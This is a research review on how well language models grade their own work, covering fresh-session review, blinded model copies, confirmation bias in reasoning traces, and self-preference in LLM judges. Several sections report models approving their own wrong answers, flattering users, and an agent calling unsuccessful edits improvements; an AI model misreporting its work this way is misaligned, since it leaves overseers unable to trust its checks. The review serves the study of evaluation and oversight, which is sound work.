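The reviews in the original session were in Korean, while those in new sessions were in English. Claude may review better in English, which would favour the new sessions. But the scoring program compared keywords with a Korean list of errors, which would favour the original session. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) points out that the reviewer in the new session also lacked the user's original request. This later study mainly tests reviewers from other companies, but it reuses these results. The reviewer that got the request in a new session is in one respect a better comparison with the same-session reviewer, because both knew what the user had asked for. It scored 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for the same-session reviewer. Song didn't test this difference for significance, and the language also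 differed between the two sessions, but the result doesn't support the idea that removing the conversation helps.

The strongest result in the corrected paper is the difference between a review in a new session and a second review in the original session, 28.6% compared with 21.7% (p = 0.004). The second review had a precision of only 21.0%, so repeating the review mostly added noise. Even this difference disappeared in run 3, and the second reviewer could see its first review as well as the original conversation. The result is a reason not to keep asking for reviews in the same session, but it doesn't show that the first review in that session was biased.

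Earlier verdicts can affect later ones even when the model is grading a different item. *AMEL* (2026) tested 12 models that graded many items in one conversation, and found that a run of mostly negative or mostly positive verdicts shifted the next verdict in the same direction. The effect was small but statistically significant in ten of the models, and five earlier turns had as much influence as fifty. Mostly negative runs had about 1.5 times as much influence as mostly positive ones. Grading each item in a new session would avoid this bias, which can make a grader too strict or too lenient.

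### Accepting a correct fix

Guey and Bougault studied errors that models made on their own and that a program could verify. They used prompts from IFEval, which set requirements such as writing only in capital letters or including a certain word. They kept drafts that broke at least one requirement and found an edit for each that fixed the problem without breaking another requirement. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, while a fresh grader did so in a new session.

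If models defend their own writing, authors should reject more of these fixes than fresh graders do. Authors rejected 15.3% and fresh graders rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7).

The fresh grader was always from a different model family, so the comparison changes both the context and the model. The breakdown of the 85 drafts shows how much this matters.

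| Author of the draft | Drafts | Fixes rejected by the author | Fixes rejected by fresh graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |

The authors rejected fixes at similar rates, and almost all the variation came from the fresh graders. Authors rejected fixes about 4 percentage points more often than fresh graders did on drafts by GPT-4o mini and Gemini, but about 20 points less often on drafts by Claude and Llama. Strict fresh graders could therefore hide a moderate bias in the authors. Guey and Bougault conclude only that the bias is "weak or absent", and warn that their test could miss effects smaller than about 13 points.

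A smaller pilot with two models and 27 drafts also found no difference. Authors and fresh graders both accepted 84.0% of the fixes. It had the same weakness, since the fresh grader was again a different model. An earlier pilot kept the grader the same and changed only the stated author. Acceptance was 44.3% for "a draft you wrote" and 43.5% for a draft credited to another AI model, but the pilot used only 11 drafts.

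Some rejections were probably sensible. The program checked only the stated requirements, so it would approve an edit that added a required name to a limerick but ruined the rhyme. In the main test, the authors justified 38 of their 39 rejections by naming a specific fault in the edit, and the other by expressing a preference for the original. A model can invent a reason for a decision it has already made, so these explanations don't prove that the authors were impartial.

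### Consulting a blinded copy

Normally, a person or program outside the conversation has to start a new session. Christian and Mazor tested whether a model could start one itself. They gave GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B a tool that sends a prompt to a copy of the same model in a new session and returns the copy's answer. The model can leave anything that might bias the copy out of the prompt.

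Their first experiment used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the race and gender of the person. The researchers compared each model's answers with those it gave when the prompt left out both. They measured the gap in log-odds, where a difference of 1.34 changes the odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 3.8.

Several instructions to disregard race and gender moved the answers further from the blinded ones, as the average gaps show.

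| What the model was told | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| To answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| To answer from a redacted version placed in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups. But a model can treat groups more equally on average and still answer individual cases differently than it would have without the information. The redacted version is the closest parallel to self-evaluation, because it resembles asking a model to forget that an answer is its own while the conversation is still in its context. This version removed the significant average bias but left the individual answers far from the blinded ones.

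Supplying the models with a blinded copy's answer worked better. Both models usually adopted that answer, and their decisions no longer showed significant bias for or against any group. The models were less reliable when they had to call the copy themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in these calls, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of them.

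The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, in 60 disputes such as an argument between roommates about cleaning. Each prompt contained both sides and identified one as the user's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. Using a blinded copy, which saw the two people only as "Person D" and "Person Q", reduced the bias in both models but didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

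Neither experiment asked a model to grade its own answer, so they can't show that a blinded copy would grade more accurately. But they do suggest a risk in sending the copy's grade back to the original conversation for a final decision. The model there can overrule the grade, and may do so more often when the result conflicts with its preferences. Using the copy's grade as the final one avoids this.

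### Tests of newer models

Most tests of newer models cover either fresh-context or same-conversation grading, but not both. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review their own solutions in a separate call. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 71.6% to 84.5% because it fixed 21 solutions and broke six. Claude's stayed at 91.4% because it fixed three and broke three.

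A new session can evidently help one model but not another. Xiang and colleagues didn't have GPT-5.5 review its code in the original conversation, so their results don't show how much of its gain came from the new session. The reviewer also wrote the final program, so some of the gain may come from a second attempt at the problem.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that worked on tasks through a command line and checked their solutions in the same session, often by running tests. They detected 61% of their wrong solutions and accepted 90% of their correct ones. When a check found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time. These models could run their code, unlike the reviewers in the study by Xiang and colleagues, so the difference in results can't be attributed to grading in the same session.

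One paper, *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), compared grading with and without partial blinding in the same models. The models either judged a solution with all of it in view, or wrote questions about its individual steps, answered each question without seeing the solution, and then compared their answers with it. The second method raised the share of errors caught from 55% to 59% without rejecting more correct solutions. Some of this modest gain may have come from breaking the problem into smaller questions.

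A separate judge may also be unable to tell whether the work succeeded. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent repeatedly edit a sign-up page to attract more simulated users. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the changes did not increase sign-ups. A separate judge read the page and the changes, but 44% of the changes it accepted made the results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

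On another task, where the page showed whether it met the goal, the same judge made no false acceptances. The judge was a different and stronger model, so the study can't separate the effect of a new session from the effect of changing models. It shows that grading in a separate session is of limited use when the text lacks the evidence needed for the grade.

### Why only some comparisons found a difference

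The effect was clearest in the code experiment, where models graded their own mistakes. In Song's experiment, the errors were planted, so they didn't come from the model's own reasoning. Khullar and colleagues found a much weaker rise in ratings for code by other models, which suggests that the effect would be smaller for planted errors.

Authorship can't explain all the differences, because the models in Guey and Bougault's study had also made the mistakes themselves. Their task was easier, though, because a proposed fix shows the model where the fault is, so it only has to compare two versions. A model that rates a patch has to find the fault without help, and a general impression that the patch works can raise its score. In earlier experiments, models often abandoned a visible answer when the prompt supplied an argument for another, which fits this explanation.

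The experiments also differed in what they withheld from the fresh grader. In the code experiment, the grader still had the bug report, which showed what the patch was meant to do. Song's fresh reviewer had neither the conversation nor the original request. Without the request, a reviewer may excuse fewer mistakes but may also miss those that only the request would reveal, and these effects could cancel out.

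Neither null result is precise enough to contradict the code experiment. Song's new-session reviewer scored 37.2% in one run and 23.7% in another, a difference nine times the 1.5-point gap between the sessions. In Guey and Bougault's study, the choice of fresh grader affected the results more than anything else the researchers changed.

When a model reviews its own code, the evidence favours a new session that includes the task and the code but not the earlier conversation. Even then, the model can be very lenient. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models used a fresh context to grade their own answers to questions about medical images, and on average they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

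## Confirmation bias in the model's reasoning

A model that approves its own wrong answer may be showing confirmation bias, or it may have repeated the answer without looking for evidence. Researchers can't distinguish the two by measuring whether the model becomes more confident after seeing an earlier answer, because its confidence can rise without any new evidence. They need a record of what the model does after it settles on an answer, such as the tests it runs or the reasoning it writes.

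### Wason's rule-discovery task

Wason's number game produces such a record, because every triple a player proposes is a test. Suppose a player who has seen 2-4-6 guesses "even numbers that go up by two". The triple 8-10-12 is a confirming test because it fits the guess, and 1-2-3 is a falsifying test because it doesn't. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so he would have said yes to both, but only the yes to 1-2-3 would show the player that the guess was too narrow. Six of the 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 eventually got it right.

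Jhaveri and colleagues adapted the task for language models. Their count of eleven models includes three that appear twice, with and without a reasoning trace. Each played 80 games of 45 turns, stating a guess and then proposing a triple in every turn. All eleven mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess. Falsifying tests, meaning triples that didn't fit the guess, made up between 12% and 42% of the total.

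The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. With Think-in-Opposites, the player has to pick a property of the last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property, such as a decreasing triple after an increasing one. With Dual-Goal, the player has to look for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. The paper reports that these prompts raised the average rate of rule discovery from 42% to 56%, but that average covers only the six models with a reasoning trace.

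| Average share of games in which the model found the rule | No added prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with a reasoning trace | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without one | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Over all eleven, the average rose from 32% to 39%.

Reduced confirmation bias may not be the only reason for the gain. With Think-in-Opposites, QwQ 32B found the rule in 59% of games, up from 50%, although its ratio of falsifying to confirming tests barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. Turning on the reasoning trace raised Qwen3 32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The prompts also make a player's triples more varied, which could help regardless of the player's guess.

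Confirming tests can be useful too. One of the starting triples was −9, 55, −71, which fits both "all odd" and "at least one multiple of 3". If the hidden rule is "at least one multiple of 3" and a player guesses "all odd", the confirming test 1-5-7 gets a no, which refutes the guess.

Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (*FALSIFYBENCH*, 2026) criticise Jhaveri and colleagues for not tracking how each guess relates to the hidden rule. They designed a version of the task with words, in which the first guess is usually too narrow. For example, a player might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". If the player guesses "vertebrates" and proposes only more vertebrates, it will always get a yes. To discover the mistake, it has to propose an animal that isn't a vertebrate, such as a spider.

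Twelve models played 100 games each. Models without reasoning training used confirming tests 66% to 82% of the time. GPT-5.2-Chat used them 27.3% of the time and won 75% of its games, more than any other model. Even after controlling for differences between models, games with more confirming tests were less likely to be won. The estimated odds of winning with only confirming tests were about a sixtieth of the odds with none. This correlation may not be causal, because a player that can't think of a broader category may also struggle to think of a good falsifying test.

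Some models favour confirming tests even where such tests can't expose a wrong guess, but GPT-5.2-Chat mostly avoided them. It often made a different mistake in the games it lost. In 92% of them, it guessed at least once about spelling, such as whether every word began with the same letter. However, lost games run for the full 20 turns, which leaves more time for odd guesses.

### Carrying the habit over to mathematics

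Jhaveri and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models on the tests the models had proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites prompt, then removed the prompt. The trained models got better at the number game and at a second task, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine.

The trained models also improved at revising their answers to math problems. When a model's first answer was wrong, the researchers told it so and allowed up to five more attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 60% after this training, compared with 33% for the untrained version. On a harder set, training raised its score from 30% to 40%. The 32-billion-parameter model gained seven points on AIME and two on the harder set, but neither gain was statistically significant.

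The researchers had told the model that its answer was wrong, so it only had to find a different one. This result therefore doesn't show that the training makes a model doubt its answers. The scores also include problems that the model solved on its first attempt, so some of the gain may not come from revision.

### How often rechecking changes an answer

When a model rechecks an answer in its reasoning trace, nobody has told it that the answer is wrong. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied this kind of rechecking in eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 traces per model. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each trace and marked every line that contained an answer to the problem or a value one trivial step away from it. People who checked a sample of 426 marked answers agreed with about 94% of them. The paper calls the text between two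 successive answers a reflection.

More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, meaning that the model kept its answer, whether right or wrong. Usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

These figures depend on how often there was anything to correct, so they are not clear evidence of strong confirmation bias. On average, the first answer was right 76.8% of the time, and a perfect checker would confirm all of those answers. Models also restate right answers, which adds confirmations. For example, if the right answer is 7 and a trace contains the answers 5, 7, 7, 7, 7 and 7, the model fixed its only mistake, but only one of its five reflections (20%) is corrective.

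Accuracy before and after reflection is a better measure. It rose 2.6 points, to 79.4%. About 23% of first answers were wrong, so reflection reduced the number of errors by roughly 11%, even after counting the right answers it changed to wrong ones. The effect differed greatly between easier and harder problems.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer right | Final answer right | Errors repaired (net) |
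|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | MATH-500 (easier) | 85.2% | 90.8% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | AIME 2025 (harder) | 33.8% | 35.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | MATH-500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MATH-500 | 95.2% | 98.4% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | AIME 2025 | 85.8% | 86.2% | 3% |

The 7-billion-parameter model got two-thirds of its first answers on AIME 2025 wrong and corrected almost none of them, so high accuracy can't explain the lack of corrections there. The most likely explanation is that the models couldn't solve the harder problems on a second look. A general reluctance to abandon an answer is a weaker explanation, because the same models abandoned many wrong answers on MATH-500, although some of those corrections may not be real. If gpt-oss-120b marked an intermediate value as an answer, the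 model being tested would seem to have made an error and then fixed it.

When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3 8B after its first answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. In a second version, the model could continue to its third answer on questions that a small classifier picked out as likely to benefit from reflection. This saved 24.5% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. The 3.8-point loss in the first version, which Kang and colleagues call modest, increased the error rate by about a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%.

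Training on examples of correction didn't make models better at correcting themselves. Kang and colleagues trained models on sets in which 0% to 100% of the problems had a trace containing a correction, and the chance that a right answer immediately followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%. Tsui had found that training on reasoning traces helped a model recover from planted errors, whereas Kang and colleagues tested models on their own errors. Training on longer traces with more reflection did improve accuracy, almost entirely because the models' first answers got better.

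### Reasoning that strengthens a first opinion

A mathematical answer either changes or stays the same, but a forecast can shift by degrees. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this to test whether reasoning pushes a model further towards its first opinion. They relied on a property of Bayesian reasoning: nobody should be able to predict the direction of a change of belief from the starting belief alone. If b is the starting belief and Δb is the change, then

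E[Δb | b] = 0.

Suppose a model starts with 80% confidence in its answers to many questions. Its confidence may rise on some and fall on others, but it should still average 80% at the end. If the average would predictably rise to 85%, the model's initial confidence should have been 85%.

He and colleagues fitted a line to the observed changes,

Δb = M × b + constant + error,

and used the slope M as their score. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones. GPT-4o estimated the belief expressed at each step of a model's reasoning, and its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two people.

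The six models answered forecasting questions, debated contested opinions and decided whether to accept scientific papers. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. Across all the experiments, M averaged 0.075 without a special prompt and 0.072 with a prompt to think critically. An M of 0.075 means that a belief that starts at 80% moves, on average, 4.5 percentage points further upwards per step than one that starts at 20%. Higher values of M were also associated with less accurate forecasts.

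This is better evidence of confirmation bias than repetition would be, because the models moved further in the direction they already favoured. Random errors in GPT-4o's estimates can't easily explain it. If an estimate of the starting belief is too high by chance, the next change will look too low, which makes M smaller. But a model may open with a cautious sentence and only later state the conclusion it favoured from the start. Its expressed belief would then become more extreme even if its reasoning didn't influence its opinion.

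*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that when Mistral 7B strongly favoured one answer to a common-sense question at the start, it wrote shorter reasoning that focused on that answer and gave fewer reasons against the others. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but an unbiased model might also write this way if the question was easy.

### Letting the grader read the reasoning

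One-sided reasoning could also mislead a grader that reads it later. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models grade answers with and without the reasoning trace that led to them. The grader replied with one word, "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. The next table counts "certain" as acceptance and covers 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set. The percentages are calculated from the paper's reported error rates.

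| Answers by | Grader | Right answers accepted, without → with trace | Wrong answers accepted, without → with trace | Balanced accuracy, without → with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 67% → 55% |
| Qwen3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 81% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78% → 98% | 18% → 94% | 80% → 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% → 78% | 12% → 63% | 90% → 57% |

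When DeepSeek-V3.1 graded its own model's bare answers, it rejected most of the wrong ones. With the traces, it accepted almost everything.

Tu and colleagues argue that strong graders can sometimes use a trace to spot errors. When Claude saw Qwen's traces, it rejected more of Qwen's wrong answers, and its overall agreement with the correct verdicts rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But it also rejected far more right answers, and its balanced accuracy fell. Fewer than a quarter of Qwen's answers were right, so almost any grader would have raised its overall agreement by becoming stricter. DeepSeek-V3.1's balanced accuracy rose slightly with Qwen's traces, from about 73% to 76%.

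Showing the trace also made graders more lenient in mathematics. Qwen3 8B graded 70 right and 70 wrong answers of its own. It accepted 37 of the wrong ones without the trace and 59 with it. GPT-4o accepted one without the trace and six with it. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, as its grading accuracy rose from 52.9% to 63.6% with the trace.

The researchers tested what makes a trace convincing by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. At the start of the trace, these sentences reduced Qwen3 8B's acceptance rate from 91.0% to 61.0% and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. They had less effect at the end. Because the sentences have no bearing on whether the answer is true, the graders were responding partly to how coherent the text was, although an irrelevant opening may be a reasonable sign of a confused author.

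In a separate test, Qwen3 models answered a question and judged their answer in the same reply. The 8-billion-parameter model accepted 61.4% of its answers. As a separate grader, it accepted 61.7% with the trace and 53.7% without it. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, accepting 71.5% in the same reply, 70.9% as a separate grader with the trace, and 60.2% without it.

Tu and colleagues conclude that the presence of the trace causes the leniency, whether or not the grader is a separate model. The results for these two models support that, but the results for the 32-billion-parameter model can't help decide the question, because as a separate grader it accepted about 84% with the trace and 85% without. It accepted 79.5% when it judged itself.

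None of these graders could write out reasoning before giving a verdict. A grader that can work through the problem might be less swayed by a misleading trace.

### When the trace conflicts with new evidence

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) tested whether a model follows its old reasoning after the facts have changed. They took questions from HotpotQA, which require information from two passages, and wrote a second version of the passages that led to a different answer. In one example, they changed Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. After a model wrote a reasoning trace from one version, they gave it the other version along with the old trace and asked for an answer. They kept only cases in which each trace clearly stated the answer supported by the passages it was based on.

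Qwen3 14B had 638 such pairs of passages. The table shows which source its answers followed. The remaining answers matched neither source or both.

| What the model did | Followed the old trace | Followed the new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Continued from the old trace | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Continued after an instruction to verify the trace | 73.6% | 12.9% |
| Answered in a separate request, without new reasoning | 34.0% | 60.1% |
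| Reasoned again from the new evidence | 4.4% | 86.6% |

The instruction to verify explicitly told the model to follow the evidence if it disagreed with the old trace, but this made no useful difference. The model had almost no room to carry out the instruction, because the old trace was already complete and the model went straight to a short answer. Including the trace, the output averaged 77.0 tokens with the instruction and 76.8 without it, so the model can't have written out a check. The 73.6% figure is therefore better evidence that an instruction can't replace a check than that Qwen checks badly.

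When Qwen reasoned again, it followed the new evidence almost as often as it had originally reached the right answer from the same passages (90.2%). The prompt still included the old trace but described it as earlier notes that might be outdated or wrong. Li and colleagues therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from the warning and how much from the new reasoning.

Much of the benefit of a separate request came from placing the new evidence after the trace. When the researchers put the evidence first, Qwen followed it in only 28.8% of conflicts instead of 60.1%. Stating that the trace was Qwen's own earlier reasoning raised the figure to 66.2%, so a preference for its own work doesn't explain why Qwen followed the trace.

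These results look more like repetition than a biased search for support. In related tests, Qwen3 4B and 14B had almost the same accuracy with only the last line of a trace as with the whole trace, so they seem to have used mainly the conclusion. When the researchers replaced the correct answer inside a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage, between 40% and 64% of previously right answers became wrong, depending on the Qwen3 model's size, even though all the evidence was still in view.

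### What to show the model in a second pass

How much a model can copy in a second pass depends on what it is shown. If it sees only the question and any source documents, it has no earlier answer to copy and has to solve the problem again. Bertolazzi and colleagues' game suggests that some models choose poor tests even when they start afresh, but they don't inherit a finished conclusion. The drawback is that this produces a second answer instead of a grade, and two essays or large programs are difficult to compare.

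A model can grade an answer directly when it sees only the answer, without the reasoning trace. For factual questions, Tu and colleagues' results favour this over including the trace, most clearly when a model grades answers from DeepSeek-V3.1. The answer alone can still sway the grader, so it is sensible to have the model solve the problem before showing it the earlier answer. None of these studies compared this procedure with the alternatives on the same answers, so the recommendation is an inference from separate experiments.

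The trace is worth showing when someone needs to find the step that went wrong, or when the reasoning itself is being graded, as in a proof. If the trace has to be in the prompt, Li and colleagues' results support putting the source documents after it and having the model work out the answer again before it gives a verdict.

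## Biases and errors that remain when the same model grades in a fresh context

A new session can hide the conversation, the reasoning trace and the author's name from the grader, but the grader still has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds to text. It may therefore favour writing that resembles its own, and it may repeat the mistake that led to a wrong answer. Researchers mostly study these problems separately, although both can lead a model to accept its own wrong answers and many experiments can't distinguish their effects.

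### Recognising its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B wrote summaries of news articles. Each model then saw pairs of unlabelled summaries, one of its own and one by another model or a person. It judged which summary was better and, in a separate prompt, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

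The models also seemed to favour their own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues didn't compare the verdicts with human ratings, but they tested for favouritism indirectly. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's. If GPT-3.5 judged by the same standard, it would give its own summaries 30%, and the two figures would add up to 100%. The actual sums were higher. This doesn't prove favouritism, because the sum can also exceed 100% when a grader can't tell the summaries apart. If that were true of GPT-3.5, it would give its own summaries 50%, and the sum would be 120%.

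The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths of two summaries, fell on the same line. In another test, the researchers labelled the summaries with their authors' names and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2.

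Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. Their training also made the models more confident in their choices between summaries, which could have raised both scores.

### Familiar wording

A model could also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that models prefer familiar text, which they measure by perplexity:

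perplexity = e^(−average),

where "average" is the average log probability of the text's tokens. If a model gave every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and at 1/4 it would be 4. Lower perplexity means that the text is more predictable to that model. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity, because the model wrote them by picking tokens to which it gave a high probability.

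The researchers first measured self-preference on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared replies from two models. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When they preferred the other model's reply, GPT-4 agreed 42.5% of the time. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. Three of the eight undervalued their own replies.

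Some of GPT-4's gap probably comes from its lead over the other models. People preferred its reply in about 88% of the pairs where they chose a winner, so the votes against it may include many close calls and careless choices. A fair judge would also have chosen GPT-4's reply in some of those cases.

Wataoka and colleagues then compared how often models and people chose the more predictable reply, the one with lower perplexity. Four of the six open models favoured low-perplexity replies more than people did, and it made little difference whether the reply was the model's own. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also reacted to perplexity more than people did. The researchers couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, which had the largest bias, because its perplexity wasn't available.

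Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges also prefer answers from related models. Judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared answers to 194 prompts. No judge saw its own text, but some of the answers came from another model in its family. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the related judge than from the other three judges on average.

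Keeping the answers fixed in this way was essential. Simply measuring how much more a judge supports its own family than the others would have given Qwen a bias of 16.0 points and Yi a bias of about zero, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. With the answers fixed, the bias was 7.6 points for both.

Answers from the judge's own model family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, and other answers had a perplexity of about 4. When Awuni and colleagues added perplexity to their statistical model, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. This supports the familiarity explanation, though the evidence is correlational and a smaller family effect remained.

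### Current models with the author hidden

Self-preference also appears in much newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. The researchers compared the place a model gave its own answer with the average place the other seven gave it:

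rank bias = average place from the other judges − place from the model itself.

On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The table shows the average places, calculated from the paper's win rates and rank biases. It also shows how many more points, on a scale from 0 to 5, each model gave its own answer than the other judges did.

| Model | Place from other judges | Place from itself | Extra points from itself |
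|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | −0.09 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers near the top but scored them lower than the other judges did. Its scores are probably strict in general, and the extra points it gives its own answers don't make up for that. A model that ranks its own answer first might therefore reject the same answer when it has no others to compare, as is more common in self-evaluation.

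Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking on 200 of the questions with the authors' names visible. The average bias was slightly larger with the names hidden (1.24 places) than with them visible (1.15), so hiding the names doesn't remove this bias.

The ranking may not reflect favouritism. A model that ranks long answers with many references highly, whoever wrote them, will probably write such answers itself. The study has no completed review by doctors, so it can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or the other judges ranked Sol's answers more accurately.

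### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

When a task has a known answer, researchers can check whether a model that prefers its own answer is right or biased. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models judge pairs of answers to mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks. One answer in each pair was the judge's own, and the other came from one of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position.

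Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on factual questions and 0.90 in programming. Stronger models chose their own answers more often and were usually right to do so. In mathematics, when only one of two solutions was correct and Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own, its own was correct 97% of the time.

But when Qwen's solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen's solution was rarely the wrong one. Suppose it is right in 96 of 100 pairs. If Qwen always chooses its own solution when it is right and 86% of the time when it is wrong, it chooses its own about 99 times, and 96 of those choices are correct.

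The 97% figure means that the model's preference for its own answers is mostly justified, but the 86% figure shows that it would be little help in finding its own mistakes. More capable models also had a stronger tendency to prefer their own wrong answers, both in mathematics and on factual questions. Chen and colleagues found that this tendency weakened when judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and weakened further in models trained to reason at length.

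### A baseline for grader quality

Choosing its own wrong answer doesn't necessarily show that a model prefers its own work. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, in which case it could choose another model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with one from another model.

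Suppose a question asks how many minutes there are in a week. The right answer is 10,080, but the judge wrote 10,800. When it compares the two, it gives its own answer a 60% chance of being better. The researchers then replace 10,800 with another model's wrong answer, such as 9,600, and the judge gives that one 55%. Earlier studies would count the whole 60% as self-preference. The new measure counts only the difference:

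self-preference = 60% − 55% = 5 points.

A judge that tossed a coin would score 50% on the old measure and zero on the new one.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier studies, including those by Chen and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues. Each result covered one model on one set of tasks, and only 51% of the results still showed statistically significant self-preference. On average, 89.6% of the self-preference found with the old measure also appeared with the substitute answers.

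The baseline particularly weakens the original result for GPT-4. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average 49% chance of being better than the alternative, compared with about 67% for other models' inferior summaries, so it judged its own summaries more harshly. This comparison covers only 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were inferior.

Some self-preference remained after the researchers subtracted the baseline, mainly in larger models. On MMLU, Qwen2.5 72B had a self-preference score of 62.0% for its own wrong answers, and 19.3 points of that remained after the subtraction. The researchers also found that reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference much less consistently than Chen and colleagues had reported, and on some tasks it increased self-preference in Qwen models.

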